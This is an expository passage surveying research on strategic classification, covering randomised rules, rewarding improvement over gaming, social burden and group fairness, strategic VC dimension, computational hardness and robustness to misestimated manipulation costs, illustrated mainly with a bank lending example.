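A scorer can also keep participants uncertain without keeping its rules secret. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) studies a scorer who publishes several rules and the probability of using each, then draws one at random for every decision. The best random mixture can't be worse than the best single rule, because the scorer can give one rule a probability of 100%.

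Suppose a bank asks for a rent record and a tax record but can afford to check only one of them. Good borrowers have both and defaulters have neither. Forging either record costs 6, and a loan is worth 10. If the bank always checks the rent record, defaulters forge it and gain 4. If the bank tosses a coin to decide which record to check, one forgery gives defaulters only a 50% chance of a loan, which is worth 5, and two forgeries cost 12. Neither is worthwhile, so defaulters don't forge anything, an effect Geary and Gouk call deterrence.

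Random rules can have two other effects. In dilution, participants still game one rule but succeed only some of the time. In settling, a participant whom one rule already accepts decides that a better chance of acceptance isn't worth the cost. Settling can hurt good borrowers. For example, a borrower with a genuine rent record but no tax record would not pay 6 to raise the chance of a loan from 50% to 100%, so the bank would turn that borrower away half the time. Random rules therefore help only if they stop more unqualified people than qualified ones.

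Geary and Gouk tested rules that choose at random between two decision trees, which classify people through a series of yes-or-no questions. Across the levels of gaming difficulty they tried, the largest gains in accuracy over the best single tree were 13 percentage points on credit-card fraud, 8 on consumer credit and 15 on house data. Each gain was measured on a single split of the data. Randomizing made no difference when gaming was almost effortless or too hard for anyone, and using more than two trees added little.

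They also compared random rules with secret ones. On the fraud data, a single secret tree at first did at least as well as the published mixture. After participants had shared about 100 decisions, they knew enough about the secret tree to push its accuracy below the mixture's, even though 5% of their reports were wrong. With the mixture, participants could not learn which tree the scorer would draw next by sharing information.

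Random rules treat identical applicants differently, which many people would consider unfair. Björkegren and colleagues object that random rules also undermine a main purpose of transparency, letting people know how they are evaluated. Geary and Gouk answer that a single strict rule also rejects good applicants, often those least able to game it. They accept that the scorer may need outside audits to prove that it draws at random.

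The bank would also have to prevent repeated applications. A defaulter who could use the same forged record twice would have a 75% chance of getting a loan on at least one attempt. That chance is worth 7.5, more than the forgery costs.

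## Telling gaming from improvement, and who pays for robustness

Most methods for planning ahead treat every response as gaming. But an applicant who pays off a credit card before asking for a loan owes less and has become a better risk, so the bank should want that response. *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (2020) gives the example of motorists, who may drive more safely if their premiums depend on how they accelerate and brake.

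The best threshold depends on whether applicants game the score or actually improve. Suppose every added point in the lending example is a real improvement, so anyone who raises their score to 60 will repay. If the bank publishes a threshold of 60, everyone who starts at 50 or above gets a loan and repays it, so the bank makes good loans to 50% of applicants instead of 40%. A threshold of 70, which is best against gaming, would lose those extra loans because applicants who start between 50 and 60 couldn't raise their scores that far. The bank's old records look the same in both cases, so the bank can't use them to decide which threshold to publish.

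### Rewarding the right kind of effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, model a participant who divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. If $e_j$ is the effort spent on action $j$, feature $i$ has the value

$$F_i=g_i\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ji}\,e_j\Big)$$

where $\alpha_{ji}$ measures how much action $j$ contributes to feature $i$, and $g_i$ is an increasing function without increasing returns. The scorer sees the features but not the effort.

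Their example is a teacher who grades a test and homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one of them. If the test counts for a share $w$ of the grade, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade, an hour of cheating adds $3w$ and an hour of copying adds $3(1-w)$. Studying therefore raises the grade fastest when $w$ is between one third and two thirds, even though cheating raises the test mark faster and copying raises the homework mark faster.

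It works because replacing an hour of study would take 80 minutes, 40 of cheating and 40 of copying. If study added only 1 point to each mark, replacing it would take 40 minutes, 20 of each, and no grading scheme that rewards better marks could make the student study.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a similar test works in general. A scorer can induce a given mix of actions unless participants could get features at least as good by replacing some of that effort with less effort elsewhere. If some rule that rewards higher features can induce the mix, a weighted sum of the features can too, and a computer can find the weights efficiently. A review site could apply this to restaurants, which can buy fake reviews or pay people to check in. Better food raises both the rating and the number of visitors, so a ranking that balances the two gives restaurants more reason to improve the food.

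The scorer has to know how each action affects each feature, and the participant has to want the highest possible score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to pass-or-fail rules and to participants who don't fully understand the rule or the effects of their actions.

Pass-or-fail rules motivate only people near the threshold. A loan applicant with a score of 30 is too far below a threshold of 60 to try to reach it. An interest rate that fell with every point would give that applicant a reason to improve too.

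Repeated decisions can also help when gaming is easier than improvement. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) studies participants who move up and down a series of levels. Write $c_+$ for the cost of a unit of improvement, $c_-$ for the cost of a unit of gaming, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$, both below 1, for how much participants value the future and how much of an improvement lasts. No choice of thresholds can induce improvement if

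$$(1-\beta\gamma)\,c_+>c_-$$

In a single round, a participant who can game at a cost of 1 won't choose to improve at a cost of 3. With $\beta=\gamma=0.9$, the effective cost of improvement falls to 0.57, so a well-designed series of thresholds may be able to induce participants to improve.

### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

A scorer who wants to reward improvement needs to know which changes are improvements. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a software company whose hiring model counts contributions to open-source projects. Contributing may improve people's programming, or people who are already good programmers may contribute more. Rewarding contributions produces better programmers only in the first case.

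They measure improvement by how much a rule $f$ raises the average true quality $Y$ once people respond:

$$I(f)=\mathbb{E}[Y\text{ after the response}]-\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

The rule encourages improvement if $I(f)$ is positive, and gaming otherwise.

Their two-feature example fits lending. Let $X$ be how much debt an applicant has paid off, $Y$ the ability to repay a loan, and $Z$ the applicant's bank balance on the day of the application. Suppose

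$$X=U_X,\qquad Y=X+U_Y,\qquad Z=Y+U_Z$$

where the three $U$ terms are independent random influences with mean 0 and variance 1. Paying off debt raises the ability to repay, which in turn raises the balance. On old records, the balance is the better single predictor of ability. Its squared error averages 2/3, compared with 1 for debt paid off. The best prediction gives them equal weight, $(X+Z)/2$.

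Suppose each point of score is worth 1, and changing either feature by $d$ costs $d^2/2$. If the bank scores applicants by $X$, they each pay off one more unit of debt, and their ability to repay rises by 1. If it scores them by $Z$, the most accurate single feature, they each raise their balance by one unit, perhaps by borrowing from a friend for a day. This is pure gaming, because their ability to repay stays the same.

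Leaving out features that do not cause the outcome is not always necessary, though. Suppose changing $X$ by $a$ and $Z$ by $b$ costs

$$\tfrac12\big(C_{11}a^2+2C_{12}ab+C_{22}b^2\big)$$

with the costs scaled so that $C_{11}C_{22}-C_{12}^2=1$. A score based only on the balance then changes the average ability to repay by $-C_{12}$. If $C_{12}$ is negative, paying off debt makes it easier to build up a balance, so applicants do both and their ability rises. If it is positive, they let their debts grow to build up a balance, and their ability falls.

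The bank cannot learn the direction of cause and effect from these records alone. Exactly the same data could arise if the balance determined ability and ability determined how much debt people pay off, and in that case the bank would be right to reward the balance.

Miller and colleagues turn this into a proof. They imagine a procedure that always finds a rule that encourages improvement, or reports failure if none exists. Anyone who had it could work out what causes what:

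1. Run the procedure with costs that let applicants change only $X$, and ask for a rule that raises $Y$.
2. It finds one, because paying off debt raises the ability to repay. So $X$ causes $Y$.
3. Run it again with costs that let applicants change only $Z$.
4. It reports failure, because no change to the balance affects ability. So the link between them must run from $Y$ to $Z$.

In a larger network, one run per link gives the direction of every link, if the user already knows which quantities are linked. The proof also assumes that whenever one quantity causes another, some change to the first raises the average of the second.

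The theorem concerns a procedure that works for every problem, so a bank with one scoring rule might still reward improvement by luck. Miller and colleagues also think that causal knowledge is attainable. For example, the bank could help a random group of customers pay off debt and see whether they default less often than the rest.

### Learning when participants can improve

If responses are real improvements, a scorer may not need to find the exact boundary between qualified and unqualified people. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a rule learned from a limited number of records can then make no errors. In the lending example, any threshold from 60 to 70 avoids every error. At 65, applicants between 55 and 65 raise their scores to 65 and repay, while those below 55 keep their scores and the bank rightly rejects them. If nobody could respond,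 only a threshold of exactly 60 would avoid every error.

This favours cautious rules. People can make up for a threshold that is slightly too high by improving, but a threshold that is too low lets them stop improving before they are truly qualified. Attias and colleagues tested this on three real datasets and one artificial one. Cautious models sometimes made more errors at first, but these fell quickly as rejected people improved.

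The theory assumes that some rule under consideration classifies everyone correctly and that the scorer knows how far each person can improve. It also doesn't count unnecessary effort as an error. By its measure, a threshold of 70 is as good as 60, even though at 70 good borrowers have to work for loans they already deserved and nobody between 50 and 60 becomes creditworthy.

Real changes can also make things worse. An athlete who trains for strength because a test rewards it may lose endurance, which might be the quality that matters. According to *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), if every response to a rule leaves the person truly qualified, the rule makes fewer errors than it would under gaming. Otherwise it can make more, because a mistake in the rule may lead qualified people to change in ways that disqualify them.

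*Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* extends the cautious approach to people who arrive one after another, and guarantees nearly as few mistakes as any method can. Shrivastava and colleagues allow for uncertain outcomes, but assume that the chance of a good outcome depends only on a person's final features, however they got them. This assumption excludes cases like a bank balance raised by borrowing money for a day. They also find that the rule that works best against pure gaming comes closer to their goal than the rule that would work best if people never responded.

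The bank can't see some causes of repayment. Suppose applicants below 55 never repay, those above 65 always do, and those in between repay only if their families help them. If points reflect real improvement, a threshold of 65 still avoids every error, because everyone in the uncertain band can reach 65, where they no longer need help. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* proves a general version for rules that use only features that cause the outcome, provided that the uncertain region is limited and participants are willing to move far enough to leave it. If applicants were willing to raise their scores by only 5 points to get the loan, those between 55 and 60 would not try to reach the threshold, and the bank would reject some who would have repaid.

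### The burden on qualified people

When responses are gaming, good borrowers pay for robustness. With the threshold at 70, those with scores between 60 and 70 spend 5 on average to get loans they already merited. With the threshold at 60, applicants with scores between 50 and 60 would spend the same total amount to get loans they will not repay. The higher threshold therefore moves the expense from people who will default to people who will repay, without reducing total spending on gaming.

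Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost that qualified people must pay for acceptance the social burden:

$$\mathcal{B}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\hat{x}:\,f(\hat{x})=1}\mathrm{cost}(x,\hat{x})\ \Big|\ y=1\Big]$$

The average includes qualified people who bear no burden. In the lending example, a threshold $t$ between 60 and 70 has a social burden of $(t-60)^2/80$.

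| Threshold | Share of all applicants wrongly accepted | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | 0 |
| 65 | 5% | 0.31 |
| 70 | 0% | 1.25 |

Removing the second half of the errors adds three times as much burden as removing the first half, so a bank that cares about its customers might stop at 65.

Milli and colleagues prove that this conflict is general under their assumptions. They compare other rules with the one that would be most accurate if nobody responded. Any rule that is more accurate than that one once people do respond has a higher social burden. Every rule in their model is equivalent to a threshold on the probability of a good outcome, so the scorer can improve accuracy only by raising the threshold, which makes acceptance harder for some qualified people.

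The theorem assumes that responses never change the true outcome, that moving to features associated with a better outcome always costs more, and that moving to worse ones is free. Miller and colleagues point out that a scorer needs causal knowledge to construct such costs too.

Accuracy and burden can be less closely linked in practice. In experiments on real data, *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) reports that models with similar accuracy imposed very different burdens, and that the burden tended to be highest at middling accuracy. A scorer may therefore be able to reduce the burden without losing accuracy by choosing the least burdensome of several similarly accurate models.

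Milli and colleagues also examined 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Lenders typically require about 58 on this scale for loans at the best rates. Among people who repaid their debts, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so they would need to gain more points to reach a given threshold. The researchers assumed that each point was equally hard to gain and calculated each group's burden. The gap in burden widened as the threshold rose, and widened faster if points were harder for Black borrowers to gain. The scores and defaults were real, but the researchers did not observe how borrowers responded or how hard points were to gain. The study therefore shows how the burden could fall unequally, but does not measure its size.

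Common fairness checks can miss such a gap. A bank might wrongly reject 10% of good borrowers in each of two groups, but the rejected borrowers in one group might need 2 more points for approval while those in the other need 20. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) notes that equal acceptance rates among qualified people don't guarantee similar burdens.

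### Unequal costs and subsidies

Suppose the bank's applicants belong to two equally large groups with the same spread of true scores. Raising a score by one point costs 0.5 for members of group A and 1 for members of group B, so they can add up to 20 and 10 points respectively. The right threshold would be 80 for group A and 70 for group B. With a single threshold of 75, the bank accepts members of group A with true scores of at least 55 and members of group B with true scores of at least 65. It therefore lends to some defaulters in group A and turns away some good borrowers in group B.

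Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that at every sensible threshold in their model, the scorer's mistakes favour the group that finds manipulation easier. In the lending example, every threshold from 70 to 80 misjudges 5% of all applicants, and the choice of threshold changes only how those errors divide between the groups. A separate threshold for each group would avoid the errors, but Hu and colleagues note that scorers can rarely treat groups differently, especially when the law protects group membership.

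Paying part of group B's costs can hurt the borrowers it is meant to help. Suppose the bank starts with a threshold of 70, then pays half of group B's costs and raises the threshold to 80. It now makes no errors. But a group B borrower with a score of 65 pays 7.5 for a loan that used to cost 5, and one with a score of 75 pays 2.5 instead of nothing. No member of either group gains, and many lose. The bank spends 10 on subsidies for each default it prevents, so it gains if each default would have cost it more than that.

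Hu and colleagues found the same effect in a model where scores run from 0 to 1 and acceptance is worth 1. The scorer pays 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raises the threshold from 0.398 to 0.546. A member of that group with a true score of 0.35 then has to pay 0.99 instead of 0.47 to be accepted, and some qualified members who used to be accepted are now rejected. The other group is also worse off.

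These examples show that a subsidy can do harm, not that it usually does. If the bank had started at 80, the same subsidy would have helped group B without affecting group A. Hu and colleagues say a scorer can avoid the problem by classifying people as it did before the subsidy.

### When wrongful acceptance does harm

The scorer can reply that lenient rules hurt people too, since an applicant who gets a loan and defaults may end up with more debt and a worse credit record. Milli and colleagues agree that being accepted can harm unqualified people in the long run, so they leave these people's costs out of the social burden. Such later costs of gaming are also why, in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, participants can gain from a scorer who anticipates their behavior.

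*Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (Bong, 2026) studies a credit-building programme that helps some applicants and harms others. An eligibility rule can fail by excluding people the programme would help or by admitting people it would harm. If everyone can game the rule equally easily, one adjusted threshold prevents both errors. If some groups can game it more easily than others, a common threshold that excludes everyone the programme would harm must be set for the group that games most easily. In the two-group lending example, that threshold is 80, which shuts out group B's good borrowers between 60 and 70. Maximizing the total benefit, or limiting the loss to the worst-affected group, may require a different threshold.

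In the original lending example, if the threshold rises from 60 to 70, ten good borrowers out of every 100 applicants lose a total of 50. Ten applicants who would have defaulted are also denied loans that looked worth a total of 50 to them after their gaming costs, but this prevents ten defaults. If everyone's gains and losses count equally, the higher threshold is better when each default would do more than 10 worth of harm to the borrower and the bank combined.

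The choice therefore depends on how much harm a default does, how much creditworthy borrowers actually spend to raise their scores, and how many of them give up. It also depends on whether these effects differ between groups and whether the added points reflect real improvement. The reply is weaker where acceptance cannot hurt the person accepted, as with free health insurance, although others may still have to pay for it.

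Measuring the harm is difficult once people have responded to a rule. Applicants just above a bank's threshold differ from those just below it in more than whether they got a loan, because some will have paid to raise their scores. The bank would learn more by lending to a random sample of the applicants it normally rejects and comparing their finances over time with those of similar applicants it turned away. This trial would expose some people to the harm it was meant to measure, so the bank would need to keep the loans small.

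## Why accuracy on past data does not carry over to deployment

Developers usually test a model on records kept out of its training. With enough of these records, the error rate on them is a reliable estimate of the error rate on new cases, provided the new cases come from the same source. A published score can break this condition because the people it scores change the features that the model receives as input.

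### The ordinary guarantee

Suppose a bank draws $n$ past records independently from a distribution $D$, which describes how often each combination of features and outcome occurs. If the bank chose its rule $f$ before looking at the records, the share of errors

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)\neq y_i\big]$$

approaches the rule's true error rate, $\Pr_D[f(x)\neq y]$, as the number of records grows. With 1,000 records, the standard error of this estimate is at most 1.6 percentage points.

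In practice the bank chooses the rule after looking at the records, and if it has enough rules to choose from, one will fit them by luck. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures how easily this can happen. It is the largest number of cases that the rules can classify in every possible way.

Thresholds on a single score have VC dimension 1 because they can accept or reject any one applicant, but none can accept an applicant at 55 and reject one at 65. Straight lines in a plot of two features can produce all eight combinations of accepting and rejecting three applicants, but cannot produce every combination for four, so their VC dimension is 3. Linear rules on $d$ features have VC dimension $d+1$. If the dimension is infinite, the rules can fit arbitrarily large sets of records, even with random labels, so a good fit is not evidence that a rule works.

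Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, restate the standard result. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) For rules of VC dimension $v$, the rule with the fewest errors on the records comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best available error rate, with probability $1-\delta$, once the number of records reaches about

$$C\cdot\frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

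where $C$ is a constant. Halving the permitted gap takes four times as many records. Learning theorists call a set of rules learnable if some finite number of records is enough, and this is so exactly when the VC dimension is finite.

### The step that fails

After deployment, the scorer receives $\Delta_f(x)$, the features a person has after responding to $f$, so the error rate that matters is $\Pr_D[f(\Delta_f(x))\neq y]$. As past records accumulate, the share of errors on them approaches $\Pr_D[f(x)\neq y]$ instead. In the lending example, a bank that uses a threshold of 60 makes no errors on past records, however many it has, but misjudges 10% of applicants once they respond to the threshold.

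A bank that knows how people respond can fix this step. Each rule $f$ has an induced rule, $f(\Delta_f(x))$, which gives the verdict a person with original features $x$ receives after responding to $f$. For a threshold of 70, the induced rule accepts everyone whose true score is 60 or above. The bank can count the induced rule's errors on past records, and the ordinary guarantee then applies because nobody's original features depend on the rule. The algorithm for separable costs works this way.

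The records must come from people who were not responding to an earlier score. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, note that a scorer can collect such records by accepting everyone or rejecting everyone for a while, because nobody then has a reason to change anything. Neither option suits a bank, which would lose money if it lent to everyone and would not learn who repays if it lent to no one.

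Even with good records, the bank may be unable to find the best rule, may need too many records, or may be wrong about how people respond.

### Finding the best rule can be too hard

Hardt and colleagues proved that, for general costs, it is NP-hard to get very close to the best possible accuracy. This holds even if the scorer knows everyone's true label and the costs form a metric, meaning that a change costs the same in both directions and making it in steps never costs less than making it directly.

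The proof turns a logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a scoring problem. The puzzle is a list of clauses with three statements each, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to choose one statement from every clause so that no two choices contradict each other, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every such puzzle. In the scoring problem, a participant gains 2 from being accepted and loses either 1.5 or 2.5 by changing features. Only changes that lose 1.5 are worthwhile, which limits the features each participant would adopt.

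For a puzzle with three clauses, the applicants could be as follows:

- Each pair of clauses has 60 good borrowers, so there are 180 in all. The bank cannot accept the features they start with, because 180 defaulters could copy them.
- These borrowers can also move to "meeting points". Each meeting point stands for two statements, one from each clause of the pair, that do not contradict each other.
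- Each statement in each clause has 50 defaulters, who can move to any meeting point that uses it. One more defaulter starts at each meeting point.

If the bank accepts one meeting point, it lets in 60 good borrowers and 101 defaulters, which is worse than rejecting everyone. If it accepts one meeting point for each pair of clauses, all 180 good borrowers get in. When those three points use only one statement from each clause, 153 defaulters also get in, and the bank does better than by rejecting everyone. With even one extra statement, 203 defaulters get in and the bank does worse. The bank can therefore beat rejecting everyone only if the puzzle has a solution, and a fast way to find the best rule would be a fast way to solve the puzzle.

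The theorem concerns very small differences in accuracy. With 100 clauses, the best rule in this construction correctly classifies about one more applicant in 50,000 than rejecting everyone does. The proof does not rule out a fast method that always comes within one percentage point of the best accuracy. The construction also uses costs designed to encode a puzzle, and there is no reason to expect the costs of moving a credit score to encode one.

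A scorer might settle for a rule that no small adjustment would improve, but such a rule can also be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a rule that cannot be improved by changing the verdict on any single set of features is PLS-hard. This means it is at least as hard as a family of local search problems for which no fast general method is known. The usual shortcut, improving a rule step by step until no step helps, can therefore take extremely long in the worst case.

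Sundaram and colleagues' fast algorithm for linear rules covers loan applicants who all value a loan equally, but it requires a given change to be equally hard for everyone. If the difficulty varies from person to person, a fast method exists only for pure adversaries, where every defaulter wants to be accepted and every good borrower wants to be rejected. The wider class of problems that includes ordinary loan applicants is then NP-hard.

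When no linear rule classifies everyone correctly, finding the one with the fewest errors is NP-hard, even if nobody responds to the rule. Developers still routinely fit useful linear rules by minimizing a smoother measure of error and accepting a result that may not be the best. NP-hardness is therefore a poor predictor of how well a method will work on ordinary data.

Experiments with non-linear rules support the same conclusion. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* describes computing the exact response to such rules as intractable, but an approximate search was enough to improve accuracy on most of the datasets tested. Applicants would presumably struggle to compute the exact response too.

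### How many records are enough

Even with unlimited computing time, a learner needs enough records to tell good induced rules from those that fit the records by chance. Sundaram and colleagues define the strategic VC dimension as the largest number of people for whom the available rules can produce every combination of verdicts *after* those people respond. They prove that the usual formula for the number of records needed still holds when this dimension replaces $v$.

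For separable costs, the strategic VC dimension is at most 2, however complicated the rules are, as long as nobody is indifferent between acceptance and rejection. Everyone who wants acceptance can be ranked by the most costly features they can reach. A rule that accepts one of these people also accepts everyone ranked higher, so no set of rules can produce all four combinations of acceptance and rejection for two of them. People who want rejection form a second ranking with the same limit. Any three people include at least two who want the same outcome, so no set of rules can produce all eight combinations for three people.

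The dimension of linear rules on $d$ features is $d+1$, the same as without gaming, when costs are the same for everyone and behave like a distance. If everyone values acceptance equally, the people accepted are those on the right side of a parallel boundary, set back by the distance people are willing to move, so the induced rules are also linear. Sundaram and colleagues prove that the dimension stays at $d+1$ even when people value acceptance differently or some want rejection.

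If the costs of changing features can differ from person to person without restriction, the dimension is infinite even with two features. For example, ten people with nearly identical features can receive 1,024 possible combinations of verdicts. Each combination gets its own point on a circle around the group. Costs can be set so that each person can reach only the polygon whose corners are the points for the combinations that accept that person. The scorer can then produce any combination by drawing a line that separates its point from all the others, because the people who can reach that point are exactly those the combination accepts. The same construction works for any number of people.

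The table combines these results with those on computing time, for linear rules.

| Costs | Preferences | Strategic VC dimension | Finding a perfect rule, if one exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | Defaulters want acceptance at least as much as good borrowers | $d+1$ | Fast |
| Same for everyone | Any | $d+1$ | NP-hard |
| Different for each person | Pure adversaries | Can be infinite | Fast |
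| Different for each person | Defaulters want acceptance at least as much as good borrowers | Can be infinite | NP-hard |

A problem can thus be easy to compute and impossible to learn, or the reverse.

The infinite dimension depends on polygons whose number of corners grows exponentially with the number of people. Real differences in how easily people can change their features are likely to be simpler. In the Kenyan experiment, for example, the researchers described each person's skill at gaming with a single number. Filmus and colleagues give an example in which people with more resources can move further, and one of each person's two features sets the distance. Linear rules remain learnable in that example.

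They also show that identical costs are not always enough. Suppose three applicants have scores of 1⅓, 2⅓ and 3⅓, and each can change their score by up to ⅓. The scorer has one rule for each group of applicants. The rule for the first and third accepts only the scores 1.101 and 3.101, where the decimals record who is in the group. No two rules accept the same score, so the VC dimension before anyone responds is only 1. When applicants respond to this rule, the first and third can reach an accepted score and the second cannot. The other rules admit the other groups in the same way. With more applicants, the strategic VC dimension can be arbitrarily large, and Filmus and colleagues extend the construction to a single set of rules whose strategic VC dimension is infinite.

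No bank would accept only applicants who score exactly 1.101 or 3.101. Filmus and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if a fixed formula, built from arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms, describes the bank's possible rules and another such formula describes the changes each applicant can make. Their result covers linear rules, decision trees and common neural networks, with most usual measures of distance. In its most general form, however, the theorem includes a constant that nobody knows how to calculate, so a bank could be sure that some number of records is enough without knowing the number.

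Participants' responses to a rule can also make learning easier. According to *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025), they can reduce the VC dimension from infinity to 0, because many different rules may produce the same decisions once participants respond. If applicants could reach any score without effort or expense, every rule that accepts at least one score would accept everybody, and the bank would need no records to choose among those rules. But it would lend to everyone, and only 40% of applicants in the lending example repay.

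"Learnable" means that a scorer can find nearly the best of the available rules, which may still be a bad one. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* uses a stricter standard, which requires a low error rate whatever changes participants turn out to be able to make. By that standard, a scorer can succeed only if everyone is qualified or nobody is, because otherwise the unqualified might all be able to copy somebody the rule accepts. The strategic VC dimension applies only to gaming. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* proves that when responses change the true label, a set of rules can have a finite strategic VC dimension and still not be learnable.

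### When people have few possible moves

Cohen and colleagues found that every learnable set of rules stays learnable if each person has at most $k$ possible moves, such as opening a credit card or changing jobs.

A counting argument shows why. With $k$ moves or none, a person can end up with at most $k+1$ sets of features, so $n$ people can end up with at most $n(k+1)$. Rules of VC dimension $v$ can label $m$ points in at most $(em/v)^v$ ways, where $e\approx2.718$. Each combination of verdicts on the $n$ people needs its own labelling, so the rules can produce all $2^n$ combinations only if

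$$2^n\le\left(\frac{e\,n(k+1)}{v}\right)^{v}$$

For $v=3$ and ten possible moves, this fails once $n$ reaches 24, so the strategic VC dimension is at most 23. With 100 possible moves, it is at most 34. The number of records a scorer needs therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of $k$. Cohen and colleagues give examples in which this growth is unavoidable.

The bound assumes that the scorer knows which moves each person can make. Suppose instead that the scorer has a list of $G$ possible maps of who can move where, one of which is correct. If some available rule is perfect, the number of extra records needed is roughly proportional to $k\log G/\varepsilon$. No method can avoid the dependence on $\log G$ in every case.

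Getting this information takes an unusual trial, in which the scorer looks at each applicant's features and announces a rule that accepts everyone except people with exactly those features. The applicant then moves to other features within reach, which reveals one possible move. A bank running this trial would offer loans to nearly anyone willing to make a small change. Afterwards, the scorer considers the maps that fit everything seen so far and allow some rule to classify those applicants perfectly, and picks the one with the fewest moves. Without that preference, a map on which everyone could move anywhere would always fit. If no map on the list is correct, the guarantee weakens to an error of up to about $k$ times the lowest achievable with any available map and rule.

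If people arrive one at a time and the scorer must publish a rule before seeing each person's features, the worst-case number of mistakes grows in proportion to $k$ rather than $\log k$, even if the scorer has the correct map.

### Small mistakes about costs

If a bank is wrong only about what it costs applicants to raise their scores, it can lose all the accuracy it gained by anticipating manipulation. In the lending example, the bank makes no errors with a threshold of 70 if a point costs 1. If a point actually costs 0.5, applicants can raise their scores by up to 20 points, so the threshold of 70 admits everyone who started at 50 or above. The bank then misjudges 10% of applicants, the same share it would misjudge with an unadjusted threshold of 60 if a point cost 1.

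That mistake about costs is large, but Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld proved that a tiny one can be just as damaging for some populations. Suppose 90% of applicants have a true score of 59 and default, and the other 10% have a score of 61 and repay. If a point costs 1, applicants can add up to 10 points, so a threshold of 70 is perfect because those at 61 can reach it and those at 59 cannot. If a point costs 0.8, applicants can add 12.5 points, so every defaulter gets in and the bank is wrong about 90% of applicants. If a point costs 1.25, they can add only 8, and the bank rejects every good borrower.

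The theorem covers linear rules and cost functions that depend on a weighted distance. For any two such cost functions with different weights, however close, some population has a perfect rule under each, but a rule that is perfect under one makes errors under the other. The error rate is $\varepsilon$ in one direction and $1-\varepsilon$ in the other, where $\varepsilon$ can be any number up to one half. The closer the two cost functions are, the closer together the qualified and unqualified people have to be.

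Most populations are not so neatly arranged around the threshold. In the original lending example, with true scores spread evenly, using a cost of 0.8 instead of 1 causes errors on only 2.5% of applicants. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also work out a milder case, with two equally large groups whose features follow bell-shaped distributions. If each group's average is two standard deviations from the best boundary, the rule is 97.7% accurate with the correct cost. By their formula, accuracy falls to 96.3% if the wrong cost shifts the boundary by half a standard deviation, and to 75% if it shifts the boundary by two. When there are many features, small errors about each can add up to a large shift.

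Mistakes about the cost of changing a feature matter most when the feature is easy to change. If a loan is worth 10 to an applicant and each added point costs 0.2, it is worth adding at most 50 points, but a bank that believes the cost is 0.1 expects up to 100. If the true cost is 2, the same mistake of 0.1 changes the bank's estimate by only about a quarter of a point.

Assuming that gaming is easy is also risky, because the bank may set the threshold too high. If it expects each point to cost 0.5 and sets the threshold at 80, but a point actually costs 1, it turns away every good borrower who starts between 60 and 70.

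Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose planning for the worst case over a set of plausible costs. For costs between 0.5 and 1, the bank would choose a threshold of 75. It would then wrongly reject 5% of applicants if a point costs 1, wrongly accept 5% if a point costs 0.5, and make fewer errors at costs in between. For linear rules with many features, their algorithm also penalizes a rule according to how far people could raise their scores under it. This discourages heavy weights on features that are easy to change.

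The algorithm provably approaches the best worst-case result, as measured by a smoother stand-in for the error rate. The stand-in is never lower than the error rate and can be much higher, so the guarantee may be weak in practice. The guarantee also does not hold if the true cost is missing from the list. A longer list makes that less likely, but the bank must then guard against costs that may never occur.

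A scoring rule can change how much it costs participants to raise their scores. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of American colleges that stopped requiring admission tests during the pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. A college's correct measurements of these costs from one year would have been wrong the next.

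Alhanouti and colleagues' method chooses this year's rule by considering how hard gaming might be next year. In simulations partly based on real admissions data, it gave up some accuracy in the first year and made up for it in the second, partly because the rule it chose kept later gaming hard. A college using the method would need to know roughly how its rule affects the range of possible difficulty in future years, and the researchers accept that their formulas may describe the real difficulty only approximately.

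### Comparison with certified robustness

Researchers who study adversarial perturbations can sometimes avoid estimating the effort or money a change takes by fixing the allowed changes in advance. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a given radius alters a model's classification of a particular input. The proof holds regardless of the attacker's goal or the resources the change takes.

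With a threshold of 70, the bank could certify that an applicant with a true score of 58 stays rejected under any change of up to 10 points. If each point costs the applicant 0.5, the certificate is still correct, but the applicant adds 12 points and gets the loan. The certificate's usefulness therefore depends on how well the bank estimates the number of points applicants will add.

Sundaram and colleagues show that an earlier measure, the adversarial VC dimension, is a special case of their strategic VC dimension in which people act as adversaries. For linear rules with the same costs for everyone, learning is no harder with self-interested people than with adversaries. For some other sets of rules, differences in how much people value acceptance can make the strategic dimension arbitrarily large while the adversarial one stays at 1.

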